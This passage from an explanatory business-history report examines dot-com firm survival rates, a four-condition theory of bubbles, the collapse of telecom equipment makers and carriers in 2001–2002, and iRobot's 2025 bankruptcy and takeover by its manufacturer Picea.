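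The study counted as survivors 57 firms that other companies had bought, and without them the survival rate would be about 40%. It also counted 63 firms as closed because their websites were blocked from the archive. Some of those may have been open, which would make the survival rate higher.

Nearly 2,000 online marketplaces where businesses trade with each other did a little better. Tim Laseter and two colleagues found that 55% were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq's low point in September 2002, strategy+business reported. For comparison, 39% of independent American restaurants in the late 1990s lasted three years. A marketplace can stay online with very little money, though, so an active site may have hardly any trade.

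Kauffman and Wang (2008), in *Tuning into the Digital Channel*, studied a different and richer group, 130 internet companies that had gone public. By the middle of 2006, 25 had gone bankrupt or closed their internet business, 31 had merged, 32 had been bought, and 42 were left.

Kauffman and Wang used a hazard model, which estimates a surviving firm's chance of failing in a given quarter and how the firm's features change that chance. Companies that brokered transactions, such as travel agents and online stockbrokers, had about 11% of the bankruptcy risk of similar firms. Sites that connected users with each other were also safer at first, while larger companies were riskier. Both effects faded and, by their estimates, had disappeared about three years after a company listed its shares.

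These results fit what happened to the retailers, which held inventory and were neither brokers nor meeting places. But the evidence is weak, because the model estimates the effects of 11 variables from only 25 bankruptcies, and one or two more could change the answer. A company's net assets made no clear difference to its chances of survival. Cash may still have mattered, because net assets include warehouses and other things a firm cannot quickly spend.

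### Why investors lost so much when half the firms survived

A survival rate counts every firm equally, but most of the money went to a minority of firms. Of the 788 firms in the sample, 59% had raised nothing from private investors, while 138 had each raised $3 million or more. Those 138 raised $2.92 billion in total, over 90% of all the money in the sample. By 2004, half of them had closed, 17 had been sold or gone public, and 52 were still private.

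Goldfarb and colleagues calculated a yearly return of −44.5% on the 86 firms whose outcome was known because they had closed or been cashed in. If the other 52 firms had all turned out to be worth as much as the 17 successes, the return on the whole group would have been 11.1%, but the researchers think that unlikely. Survival rates count every firm equally, so a small business that might get by on modest sales without outside money has the same weight as a closed firm that had taken $50 million.

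The researchers also found no measurable link between how much private funding a firm raised and whether it survived, after allowing for its age and business model. Good firms should attract more money and do better, so the researchers read the lack of a link as evidence that getting big fast was a mistake for most firms. They also suggest that the strategy scared off small competitors who assumed the first large firm had already won, which would explain why so many of the firms that did start survived. The high survival rate is their only evidence for this, and it could have other causes.

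A firm can also survive while its shareholders lose nearly everything. Amazon stayed in business, but its shares fell about 94%, from a close near $107 in December 1999 to below $6 in the autumn of 2001. Investors lost money because they had paid too high a price for the shares. Most of the $4.4 trillion that disappeared from the Nasdaq was lost this way, including at suppliers such as Cisco, which also stayed in business.

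*The Dot.com Retail Failures of 2000* (Mahajan, Srinivasan and Wind, 2002) covers 48 listed online retailers as of December 2000. Six had gone bankrupt or were closing, and 15 of the 42 still in business had shares worth less than $1. The study lists only one, the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts, as having shares above their first price. It seems not to adjust for share splits, because it puts Amazon slightly below its 1997 price when the shares were worth many times more. But 35 of the 48 had listed in 1999, when prices were high, and most people who bought their shares then did lose money.

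### When bubbles form

Goldfarb and Kirsch later developed their work on the dot-coms into a general theory of bubbles in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Its four conditions for a bubble are an unclear business model, pure-play firms to invest in, a persuasive story and many inexperienced investors.

Each condition makes the others matter more. If nobody knows what a firm will earn, nobody can prove that its price is too high, so a good story can sway investors. A pure-play firm lets people who believe the story invest in it directly. Experienced investors might sell when the price looks unreasonable, but newcomers keep buying and can push it higher. The dot-coms met all four conditions, with hundreds of firms to bet on and many people trading shares online for the first time.

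The table applies the theory to the other four episodes. The ratings are judgements made with hindsight.

| Episode | Unclear how it would make money? | Pure-play shares or tokens? | Persuasive story? | Inexperienced buyers? | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D TV | No, makers sold sets | Hardly any; RealD came closest | Yes, after *Avatar* | Few | RealD fell about 70%, mainly because of cinemas |
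| Smart speakers | Yes | Hardly any; Sonos sold speakers for their sound | Yes | Few | No boom tied to voice assistants |
| The metaverse | Yes | Yes, Roblox and virtual-land tokens | Yes | Many | Roblox fell over 80%, the tokens about 95% |
| Robot vacuums | No, makers sold machines | Yes, iRobot | Weak | Some, in early 2021 | iRobot spiked in January 2021, then fell for years |

The theory does fairly well. The metaverse is the only one of the four that met every condition, and the only one where a whole group of prices soared and collapsed together. Smart speakers had an exciting story and no clear way to make money, but investors could buy almost nothing except shares in Amazon or Google. That suggests the mechanism requires pure-play firms.

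Four cases are too few to confirm it, though, and the metaverse case is hard to interpret because all cryptocurrencies crashed along with its tokens. iRobot's stock spiked briefly when small investors rushed into companies that professionals were betting against, then declined for a long time because of better competitors. Neither had much to do with uncertainty about robot vacuums.

The theory also explains only share prices. Amazon's losses on devices and Meta's on Reality Labs did not depend on a bubble. Neither business had its own shares, so new investors could not rush in and lose their savings within months, but the parent companies could keep spending for years at their existing shareholders' expense.

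## The equipment makers and carriers that supplied the dot-com boom

Unlike Pets.com and Webvan, which never made a profit, several of the companies that equipped the internet had been profitable for years. Cisco, a Californian maker of routers and switches (the machines that direct internet traffic), earned $2.7 billion in the year to July 2000. In *What Goes Up Must Come Down*, Kenney compares Cisco, Sun and Oracle, all Silicon Valley firms, to the merchants who sold equipment to miners in the Gold Rush. Having many customers did not protect the big network suppliers when the boom ended. Their sales fell by a third or more in 2001 and 2002, even though internet traffic kept doubling every year.

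### Why orders fall while customers are still growing

A phone company buys routers to replace old ones or to add capacity. If it owns 100 routers and replaces 10 a year, the rest of its orders depend on how fast it is growing.

| Growth that year | Routers replaced | Routers added | Total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |

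In general, a customer that owns N machines, replaces a share r of them each year and expands by a share g buys:

purchases = N × (r + g)

If growth is g₂ instead of g₁, the supplier's sales are lower by a fraction (g₁ − g₂) / (r + g₁). With growth of 5% instead of 20%, that is 15/30, or half. The customer is still expanding, and its revenue may be at a record. The supplier's sales can be this much lower even if consumers haven't lost interest, for example if the customer finds it harder to borrow or decides to use its existing machines more fully.

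The formula compares two possible budgets for the same year, but the customer's stock of machines also changes over time. After a year of 20% growth, the customer owns 120 routers. If growth then slows to 5%, it buys 18, 40% fewer than the year before.

The drop is much larger if the customer expanded too far. Suppose it bought 30 routers because it expected 20% more traffic, but traffic grew by only 5%. It now owns 120 routers and needs 105. In the second year 12 wear out, leaving 108. After another 5% of growth it needs about 110, so it buys two. In the third year it buys about 17. The supplier's sales went from 30 routers to 2 to 17 while traffic grew by 5% every year.

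Orders for longer-lasting equipment are less stable. If a customer with 100 routers replaces only 3 a year, growing by 5% instead of 20% cuts its orders from 23 to 8, or by 65%. Optical fibre, the glass strand that carries data as light, lasts for decades, so nearly all its sales depend on growth. Maintenance income is steadier because it depends on how many machines customers already own.

The effect gets stronger further up the supply chain. Suppose the router maker keeps three months' worth of parts in stock and its yearly sales drop from 30 routers to 15. It needs 15 sets of parts but can take nearly four from its excess stock, so it orders only about 11, and its parts supplier's sales fall by 63%.

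### The growth forecast that carriers relied on

In the late 1990s many carriers, the companies that run phone and data networks, expanded because they expected traffic to grow much faster than it did. An April 1998 US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate from UUNET, the internet business of the carrier WorldCom, that traffic doubled every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied traffic at AT&T and then at the University of Minnesota, pointed to that paper in a message quoted on a network engineers' mailing list (Mauch, 2010).

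Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold in a year. *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimated that traffic had only about doubled each year since 1997. Over three years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by eight, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000. American backbones, the internet's long-distance routes, carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000, 40,000 to 70,000 a year later and about 100,000 in October 2002. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the telecom crash to when investors realised that capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic.

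Even traffic that doubled every year did not keep equipment makers busy, because each dollar of equipment was carrying more and more data. By Odlyzko's figures, a single fibre with advanced equipment at its ends could carry 800 gigabits a second in 2002, while all the traffic on American backbones averaged about 300. A real network needs many routes and spare capacity for busy hours, so one fibre could not have carried it all. But carriers could handle years of growth by adding equipment to fibre they had already laid, and needed very little new fibre.

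### Five suppliers' losses

The table covers five suppliers. The figures for Nortel, a Canadian company, and Lucent Technologies are sales for the whole business, and Lucent's come from its *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Corning made optical fibre and other kinds of glass, and its figures also cover the whole business. JDS Uniphase made lasers and other optical parts that companies like Nortel and Lucent built into their systems. Its figures come from CNN/Money's *JDS posts big loss, warns* (2001) and Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002).

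| Company | Fall in sales | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 36%, from the quarter ending January 2001 to the one ending July 2001 | $1.0 billion, year to July 2001 |
| Nortel | 37%, from 2000 to 2001 | $27.3 billion, 2001 |
| Lucent | 57%, over the two years to September 2002 | $26.0 billion from continuing operations, same two years |
| Corning | 54%, from 2000 to 2002 | $6.8 billion, 2001 and 2002 |
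| JDS Uniphase | 66%, in the year to June 2002 | $50.6 billion, year to June 2001 |

JDS Uniphase, which sold to the other equipment makers, had the steepest fall. This is consistent with falls in demand growing larger further up a supply chain, though a comparison of five firms with different products and dates cannot prove it. JDS Uniphase said in its 2002 annual report that its customers were reducing their inventories, which cut its sales further. Nortel's carrier customers did the same, which also cut Nortel's sales.

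Sales fell most where they depended on new networks. Nortel's sales of optical equipment for long-distance routes dropped by 71% in 2001, from $7.9 billion to $2.3 billion, while its sales of wireless networks rose by 5%. Corning's telecom sales fell by 63% in 2002, while its other division's sales fell by 4%. Corning then cut its spending on plants and equipment by four fifths in a year, from $1.7 billion to $357 million, so the firms that equipped its factories lost orders too. Corning still reported that demand for bandwidth was growing.

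Cisco's sales collapsed in early 2001, but they still rose by 18% over the year to July because the boom had lasted through the first six months of that period. Sales were $6.7 billion in the quarter ending in January, $4.7 billion in the next and $4.3 billion in the one after that, according to Cisco (2002) and CNN/Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001).

Cisco had also bought parts for sales it never made. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said in April 2001 that demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations throughout most of calendar year 2000", according to Cisco. Parts were scarce, so the company stocked up on those with long delivery times and signed purchase commitments for more. That spring it wrote down $2.25 billion for parts and commitments it did not expect to need, equal to nearly half of the quarter's sales.

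Parts makers bore some of the loss. According to its 2001 annual report, Cisco set aside $329 million for certain purchase commitments and then settled them for $129 million less than that. JDS Uniphase, a parts supplier, negotiated with customers who cancelled contracts, and their cancellation fees made up about a tenth of its revenue in one quarter of 2002.

The largest losses in the table were mostly non-cash. When one company buys another for more than its assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill, and must write it down if the purchase turns out to be worth less. JDS Uniphase had bought several rivals with its own shares at boom prices, and accounting rules valued each purchase at JDS's share price when the deal was announced. Its $50.6 billion loss came mainly from writing down those values. Nobody had paid JDS that money, but the former owners of the companies it bought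 lost heavily if they had kept the JDS shares they received.

A $14 billion fall in Nortel's goodwill accounted for about half of its 2001 loss. The rest included real costs. Nortel cut its workforce from 95,000 to 45,000, according to The Register's *Nortel in black pit of despair* (2002). JDS Uniphase went from 29,000 employees to 9,000.

Shareholders lost most of their money even in the firms that survived. Cisco's shares fell 86%, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Corning's fell from a high of $70.25 in early 2001 to a low of $1.10 in late 2002.

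### Loans to customers who could not pay

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer or invests in it, and the customer then buys from the supplier. Some chipmakers now do this with AI developers. In the late 1990s the customers were often new local phone companies, which a 1996 American law had allowed to compete with the established ones. These new companies had few customers of their own and relied on selling shares and bonds for money.

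Suppose a maker builds equipment for $60 and sells it for $100. The customer has no money, so the maker lends it the $100. The table shows what happens if the customer repays in full, or if it goes bankrupt and repays only $30.

| | No loan, no sale | Customer repays in full | Customer repays $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit recorded at the sale | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Bad debt recorded later | $0 | $0 | −$70 |
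| Cash gained or lost in the end | $0 | $40 | −$30 |

Without the loan, the maker would only have missed a sale, but now it has spent $60 on equipment and got half of that back. The accounts look better at first because the profit appears when the equipment ships, and investors may take that profit as evidence of strong demand. When the loan goes bad, the maker also loses the customer's future orders. In practice the loss could be greater, because Nortel also lent customers money for installation and running costs.

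Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, took this furthest. Its sales staff pursued even unprofitable deals and offered loans to customers with poor credit to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates Wall Street wanted, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). The company used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000. By September 2001 it had lent customers $3.0 billion and expected to lose $2.1 billion of it, or 70%.

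Winstar, a new carrier that had borrowed from Lucent, went bankrupt in April 2001. The SEC (2004), the American markets regulator, later charged Lucent with fraudulently recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. It also charged ten people, including a former Winstar officer. Lucent paid a $25 million penalty. Unlike recording revenue fraudulently, lending to a weak customer is legal, but it can do as much damage.

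By the end of 2000, Nortel had lent or promised its customers $5.2 billion, equal to 18% of that year's sales. It had paid out only about a fifth of that, after allowing for expected losses. Its exposure fell to $2.1 billion during 2001, as several customers bought less or failed to meet the conditions for drawing the rest. But Nortel had counted on selling many of these loans to banks, which mostly stopped buying them that year.

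Bad debts were a modest part of the makers' losses. Nortel set aside about $1.1 billion for customers who might not pay in 2001, a year in which it lost $27.3 billion. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion over two years in which it lost $26.0 billion. The loans probably did more harm by raising sales during the boom, since the orders they paid for stopped when the lending did. ITBusiness.ca's *Nortel vs. the dirty last mile* reported that some people blamed Nortel's generous loans for leaving customers with stockpiles of its equipment.

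### WorldCom, Global Crossing and the cheap fibre

Most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench or laying the cable on the seabed, and extra strands add little, so each carrier sensibly laid far more fibre than it needed at the time. Several carriers did this between the same cities, and together they built too much.

Once fibre is in the ground, carrying more traffic costs almost nothing. A carrier with spare capacity would rather sell it cheaply than not at all, so prices collapsed. Odlyzko calculated that at 2002 prices, transmission for all American backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year. WorldCom alone had debts of about $41 billion, on which interest at 7% would come to $2.9 billion a year. It also had a large long-distance telephone business, but competition was cutting prices there too.

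Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12.4 billion. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

WorldCom had also committed fraud. It paid other phone companies fees to carry its calls, and from early 2001 it recorded billions of dollars of those fees as investments. If a company treats a $100 fee as an asset that lasts ten years, only $10 counts as a cost in the first year, so profit looks $90 higher even though the company has spent the full $100. WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of this in June 2002, and investigators later put the total of its false accounting at about $11 billion.

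The false accounting probably did not cause the glut of fibre. Most of it came after the downturn had begun and was meant to hide shrinking profits. It did let WorldCom keep borrowing for longer, which increased lenders' losses. At Global Crossing, the main dispute was over deals in which it swapped capacity with other carriers. The SEC's 2005 settlement concerned poor disclosure of those swaps and did not accuse the company of fraud. Other fibre builders, such as 360networks and Williams Communications, failed because they had overbuilt with borrowed money, without a scandal on WorldCom's scale.

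Lenders lost far more on the carriers than on the online retailers because the carriers had borrowed so much. WorldCom's bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar, mostly in bonds and shares of the reorganised company, and its shareholders received nothing.

The fibre still worked, and new owners bought it for a small fraction of its original cost. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-backed investor, paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing in 2003. That year the Indian company Reliance agreed to buy FLAG Telecom, another bankrupt cable owner, for about $207 million. Tyco, an American conglomerate, had spent billions of dollars on an undersea network and sold it to the Indian carrier VSNL for $130 million. None of these buyers had to earn back the original cost, so they could charge low prices and still make money. People who later used online video and other high-bandwidth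 services benefited from networks on which the first lenders and shareholders had lost money.

### Why Cisco survived and Nortel did not

In July 2001, Cisco had $18.5 billion in cash and investments, no long-term debt, and an unused $500 million credit line. Even in the year of its write-down, its operations brought in $6.4 billion of cash. It announced about 6,000 job cuts. For the quarter ending in April 2002, it reported a profit of $729 million, and its sales had stopped falling.

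Nortel borrowed to help get through the downturn, issuing $3.3 billion of bonds in 2001. Its debt rose from 6% of its total capital to 47%, partly because its losses had wiped out so much of its shareholders' equity. Its lower credit rating effectively shut it out of the market for short-term company debt. Banks that still offered it credit set conditions, including limits on its losses.

Nortel sold a wider variety of equipment than Cisco, and its wireless business grew in 2001, so the range of products does not easily explain the difference between them. Nortel's customers were mostly carriers, which cut their spending together, while Cisco also sold to ordinary companies, universities and government offices, few of which had borrowed to build networks. Cisco's service revenue also rose 42% that year, to $2.7 billion, because customers kept paying to maintain machines they had bought in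 the boom.

Nortel filed for bankruptcy protection on January 14, 2009, a day before a $107 million interest payment was due, according to the Ottawa business newspaper OBJ (2019). It had survived for years after the 2001 crash, so the crash cannot fully explain its failure. The University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014) names three causes: a market that had become more competitive and less profitable, a company too inflexible to adapt, and a "black cloud" of customer doubt.

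Customers' doubts about Nortel's future connect the crash with its bankruptcy. A carrier that buys a telephone switch expects its maker to supply repairs and new software for many years. From 2002 Nortel's customers began to study its accounts and found it financially weak, according to Research Money's *Critical errors led to Nortel's demise*, and some lost confidence that it would be there to support them. Nortel therefore lost sales, which weakened its finances further. It also had to correct its published accounts for 2001 and 2002, and its board and senior managers spent much of their time until 2006 on investigations and corrections.

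The Ottawa study should be read with some caution, because a former Nortel chief executive helped start and fund it, and the board members who had volunteered for interviews withdrew on legal advice. Its lead author, Jonathan Calof, told OBJ that Nortel "did not need to die". Lucent's history gives him some support, since it lost about as much as Nortel and lent more recklessly, yet survived to merge with the French company Alcatel in 2006.

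### Who fell first

The retail dates come partly from Quartz's *From Pets.com to Amazon, 7 companies that died in the dot-com bubble* (2025).

| Date | Online retailers | Suppliers and carriers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Boo.com, a British fashion shop, fails | |
| November 2000 | Pets.com closes | Cisco's sales are still growing |
| April 2001 | Kozmo, a one-hour delivery service, closes | Cisco announces its write-down; Winstar goes bankrupt |
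| July 2001 | Webvan closes | Nortel reports a quarterly loss of $19.4 billion; JDS Uniphase reports its $50.6 billion loss |
| January 2002 | | Global Crossing goes bankrupt |
| July 2002 | | WorldCom goes bankrupt |

The first retailers failed six months to a year before most equipment makers' sales collapsed, and the largest carriers failed a year after that. Lucent was a partial exception, because it warned investors about its profits in January 2000, before the Nasdaq peaked, and was running through its cash by the end of that year.

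The retailers failed first, but they did not necessarily bring the suppliers down, since online shops bought far less network equipment than carriers did. Retailers and carriers both depended on investors who stopped providing money during 2000 and 2001, and the retailers had less in reserve. Carriers had raised billions of dollars in advance and kept building the networks they had already begun. As a result, the suppliers' sales still looked unaffected by the crash in late 2000, and Nortel was still selling long-distance equipment in early 2001. When those projects ended, few new ones replaced them.

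## Robot vacuums: a pioneer taken over by its manufacturer

Nortel and Lucent lent money to customers that went bankrupt, and got little of it back. Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that built most of iRobot's Roomba vacuums, also had a large customer that could not pay, which was iRobot itself. Picea bought the debt iRobot owed to others and became its owner, at a time when the market for robot vacuums was growing by more than a sixth a year.

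### A growing market

Manufacturers shipped 17.42 million robot vacuums in the first nine months of 2025, 18.7% more than a year earlier, according to IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025). Shipments for the whole year grew 17.1%, according to Roborock (2026), which cites IDC. In the first nine months of 2026 shipments rose another 16.7%, to 21.6 million, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年前三季度全球家用清洁机器人出货3034.2万台，同比增长18.6%* (2026). IDC seems to have since raised its 2025 count, so the two nine-month totals are not directly comparable.

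iRobot's share of these sales was already modest. In the first quarter of 2025 the Chinese company Roborock had 19.3% of world shipments, followed by Ecovacs with 13.6%, Dreame with 11.3%, Xiaomi with 9.9% and iRobot with 9.3%, according to IDC (2025). In the next quarter another Chinese brand, Narwal, entered the top five with 8.5%, and iRobot dropped out. A year later Roborock had 23.7%, and the top five were all Chinese and together held 75%, as 박 (2026), in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, reported.

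iRobot did much better at home. News reports of its bankruptcy said that it still had 42% of the American market, but that figure is for 2024. It comes from Wong (2025), in *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, a statement to the court by iRobot's finance chief, which also gives 65% for Japan and 16% for key markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The American share was almost certainly lower by the time iRobot went bankrupt. Its American revenue fell by 33% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Selyukh (2025), and IDC ranked Roborock first in the United States for that year.

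### Falling revenue and Amazon's offer

Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded iRobot in 1990. It built robots for the military and for space research before launching the Roomba in 2002, and it has since sold more than 50 million home robots. In 2016 it sold its defence business, which left it focused only on consumer robots. These figures are from its annual reports.

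| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,565 million | +$30 million | Revenue peaks |
| 2022 | $1,183 million | −$286 million | Amazon agrees to buy iRobot |
| 2023 | $891 million | −$305 million | iRobot borrows $200 million |
| 2024 | $682 million | −$146 million | Amazon's purchase falls through |

iRobot's revenue fell by about a quarter every year. In 2022 it fell partly because retailers, which had stocked up during the pandemic, cancelled or delayed orders. The company depended heavily on large retailers, which still brought in 63% of its revenue in 2024.

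Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion on August 4, 2022. In July 2023 the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation because it was concerned that Amazon might make rival vacuums harder to find in its online store. iRobot needed money to last through the review, so it borrowed $200 million from funds run by Carlyle, an American investment firm. Amazon cut its offer to $1.4 billion to allow for the new debt.

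Amazon and iRobot abandoned the deal on January 28, 2024, after American and European regulators made clear they were unlikely to approve it. Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee, according to TechBriefly's *iRobot files Chapter 11 bankruptcy for Picea acquisition* (2025). Under the loan's terms, $35 million of that went directly to Carlyle. iRobot cut 31% of its staff, and co-founder Colin Angle resigned as chief executive.

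Tariffs added to the losses in 2025. iRobot had moved production of its robots for the American market from China, mainly to Vietnam, to avoid American tariffs on Chinese goods. The US government then announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods, which it later reduced to 20%. Wong estimated the extra cost at more than $23 million for the year, about a sixth of the previous year's loss.

iRobot's cash fell from about $134 million at the end of 2024 to less than $25 million at the end of September 2025, or by about $12 million a month. At that rate it had a runway of two months. It filed for bankruptcy eleven weeks later, on December 14, and lasted that long partly because it had stopped paying its manufacturer.

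### How the manufacturer became the owner

A contract manufacturer normally ships goods before the customer pays for them, so it is in effect lending the customer a little money. Picea's claim on iRobot grew from this ordinary trade credit, not from loans made to win orders, like those Lucent made to new phone companies.

1. iRobot fell behind. By the end of November 2025 it owed Picea about $161 million, some of it overdue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy Risks Loom* (2025). That was nearly a quarter of iRobot's revenue for the whole of 2024.
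2. iRobot ran out of buyers. It had looked for one since February, and the last candidate withdrew in October. iRobot then stopped making scheduled payments to Picea to save cash. When the two companies discussed the missed payments, Picea said that it might want to buy iRobot.
3. Picea bought the loan. On November 24 its Hong Kong subsidiary, Santrum, took over everything iRobot owed Carlyle's funds. The loan came with first claim on nearly all of iRobot's assets, including its patents.
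4. iRobot filed under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep trading while it reorganises its debts. It had already agreed a plan with Picea. Santrum would exchange the loan for 95% of the new shares and some of the unpaid bills for the other 5%.
5. The court approved the plan on January 22, 2026, and it took effect the next day.

Only Santrum voted on the plan, and it did so on the day of the filing. Shareholders had no vote, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026). American law assumes that people who will receive nothing oppose a plan, and a judge can approve it anyway. The 95% and 5% split made no practical difference, because Santrum held both claims.

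The whole debt came to nearly $350 million, with about $190 million owed on the loan and $158 million in bills. Some accounts treat the $190 million as principal, but Wong's figure includes interest. The principal was at least $183 million, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of the plan's terms. That is more than the $165 million left after the repayment in 2024, probably because iRobot had added unpaid interest and fees to the balance. The bills included $74 million that Santrum exchanged for shares, which some accounts give as the total, and another $84 million that iRobot still owed Picea after the bankruptcy.

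Although the $84 million is now a debt between two companies in the same group, Picea can claim it alongside other creditors if iRobot fails again, whereas as a shareholder it would be paid last.

Buying the loan gave Picea protection that its bills to iRobot could not. Wong reported that Santrum paid less for the loan than the lowest estimate of what iRobot would raise in a liquidation, in which a company closes and sells everything it owns. With invented figures, this would be like paying $90 million for the loan when a liquidation would raise $100 million.

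| What happens | Picea's result |
|---|---|
| Picea does not buy the loan, and iRobot liquidates | The lender takes the $100 million; Picea gets nothing for its $158 million of bills and loses a customer |
| Picea buys the loan, and iRobot liquidates | Picea takes the $100 million, $10 million more than it paid for the loan |
| Picea buys the loan and exchanges it for shares | Picea owns a working company without the loan, and iRobot still owes it $84 million |

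If the estimate was right, Picea had little risk of losing money on the loan itself. Carlyle may have accepted a low price because a liquidation takes months and often raises less than expected. No other bidder had the same reason to buy, since only Picea was also owed $158 million in unpaid bills and risked losing a large customer.

Unlike most lenders, Picea could also run the business. It employs over 7,000 people, makes its own motors and sensors, and has sold more than 20 million robots, according to *iRobot to enter Chapter 11 and be acquired by Chinese creditor* (Demaitre, 2025). It sells vacuums under its own brand, 3i, and says it also works with other brands, including Shark and Anker. It probably knew iRobot's newest models well. After the Amazon deal ended, iRobot cut costs by sharing design work with its manufacturers, and its contract with Picea was for "original design" manufacturing,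 in which the supplier helps design what it builds. Picea mainly lacked a brand that American shoppers knew.

### Who lost what

| Group | What they had | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 31.9 million shares, worth about $140 million | Nothing |
| Carlyle's funds | A loan with about $190 million outstanding | Cash, below the lowest liquidation estimate |
| Picea | About $158 million of unpaid bills | All of iRobot, which still owes it $84 million |
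| Other suppliers and landlords | Unpaid bills and contracts | Payment in full, unless they had agreed to other terms |
| Staff | About 1,100 jobs before the 2024 cuts | About 470 jobs at the time of the filing |
| Roomba owners | Robots that rely on iRobot's app | Continued app, warranty and customer support |

Most of the shareholders' loss came before the bankruptcy. *Roomba bites the dust* (Liebergall, 2025) reports that iRobot was worth $3.56 billion in 2021, so its shares had already lost 96% of their value. Even the remaining market value of $140 million looks too high, because the buyer that withdrew in October had offered far less per share than the market price.

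Other suppliers did much better than they would have in a liquidation, because Picea wanted to keep selling vacuums and so had good reason to pay the firms that ship, store and support them. Carlyle's loss is harder to work out. It almost certainly sold the loan at a discount, but it had also collected interest and the early repayment.

### Why iRobot failed while its rivals grew

Angle blames the regulators, telling Demaitre that the outcome was "avoidable" and that opposition to the Amazon deal had removed iRobot's most viable path. For shareholders he is clearly right, since they would have received about $1.4 billion instead of nothing. Amazon's profits could also have covered iRobot's losses, as they covered the Echo's.

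It is much less clear that Amazon would have saved the business. iRobot's revenue fell by 24% in 2022, and most of that year came before the deal was signed or soon after. Revenue fell by another 23% in 2024, after the deal had ended. Amazon was also cutting jobs in its own devices business by late 2022, so it might have cut iRobot as well. The long review did do some damage. iRobot borrowed heavily to get through almost 18 months of waiting, and it announced its main restructuring plan only the day after the deal ended.

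IDC puts more weight on iRobot's own choices, starting with navigation. Most Chinese makers used lidar, which maps a room by measuring distances with a spinning laser. iRobot relied for years on cameras, which IDC considers less consistent in real homes and lighting. iRobot was also late to combine vacuuming and mopping in one robot, releasing its first Roomba Combo in late 2022, years after rivals began selling such machines.

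Better technology alone was not enough, though. Neato, a Californian company, sold robot vacuums with laser navigation from 2010, before Roborock existed. The German household-goods company Vorwerk bought Neato in 2017 and closed it in 2023 after Neato missed its sales targets. Vorwerk then ended Neato's online services in 2025, so owners could no longer control their robots from the app. Vorwerk could have kept covering Neato's losses but chose to stop. iRobot had no parent company, but its customers kept their app because its largest creditor wanted the brand.

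iRobot's own experience points the same way. In 2025 it released its largest range of new products ever, including robots with lidar. Wong argued that the changes revived demand but hurt profit margins, because iRobot had also lowered its prices. American revenue still fell by a third in the third quarter. By then shoppers could get similar features from several brands, and news that iRobot might not survive could have put some of them off.

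Low prices, the usual explanation for the success of Chinese makers, are only part of the reason they won. The average robot vacuum sold for about $490 before tax in the second quarter of 2026, 7.9% more than a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). About one in six sold in Europe cost more than $800. IDC criticizes iRobot for charging premium prices while rivals offered better-equipped machines at middle and low prices. Those rivals have since moved into expensive models too.

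iRobot fell far behind Roborock, which reported revenue of 10.08 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) for the first half of 2026 and a 45.6% rise in profit to 986 million yuan (Roborock, 2026). Those six months of revenue nearly matched iRobot's best full year, though Roborock also sells other appliances. Dreame grew even faster. It ranked first in the global robot vacuum market in the first quarter of 2026 (Mitchell, 2026).

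These companies have also spread their costs over more products. Ecovacs made 69% of the window-cleaning robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and Roborock now sells robot lawnmowers. iRobot, by contrast, stopped all work outside floor care in January 2024 to save money.

Outsourcing does not clearly distinguish the companies that succeeded from those that failed. Roborock grew quickly while also relying on contract manufacturers in its early years. Ecovacs began as a contract manufacturer of vacuum cleaners for foreign brands and later built its own brand, much as Picea has done. Outsourcing became dangerous for iRobot when its sales fell, because it then owed most of its unpaid bills to the company that built its robots.

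iRobot's debt explains when the company failed and why Picea took it over better than it explains the decline. iRobot lost more than $730 million in the three years to 2024, over three times what it borrowed from Carlyle, so without the loan it would probably have run out of money sooner. But the loan put a lender ahead of the shareholders, and Picea could buy that debt. If iRobot had owed only unpaid bills, Picea would have had to negotiate alongside the other suppliers.

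Competition and slow product development therefore best explain why iRobot's sales fell. Because the Amazon deal failed, iRobot's shareholders bore the loss, and the tariffs hastened the company's collapse.

### iRobot under Picea

iRobot still has its headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts. In July 2026 it launched its first new robots in the United States since the bankruptcy. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, describes five models. The most expensive, at $1,000, has lidar, cameras for avoiding obstacles and a roller mop that slides out to reach the edges of a room. In September the company announced the Roomba Duo, which iRobot (2026) calls its first dual-unit robot vacuum.

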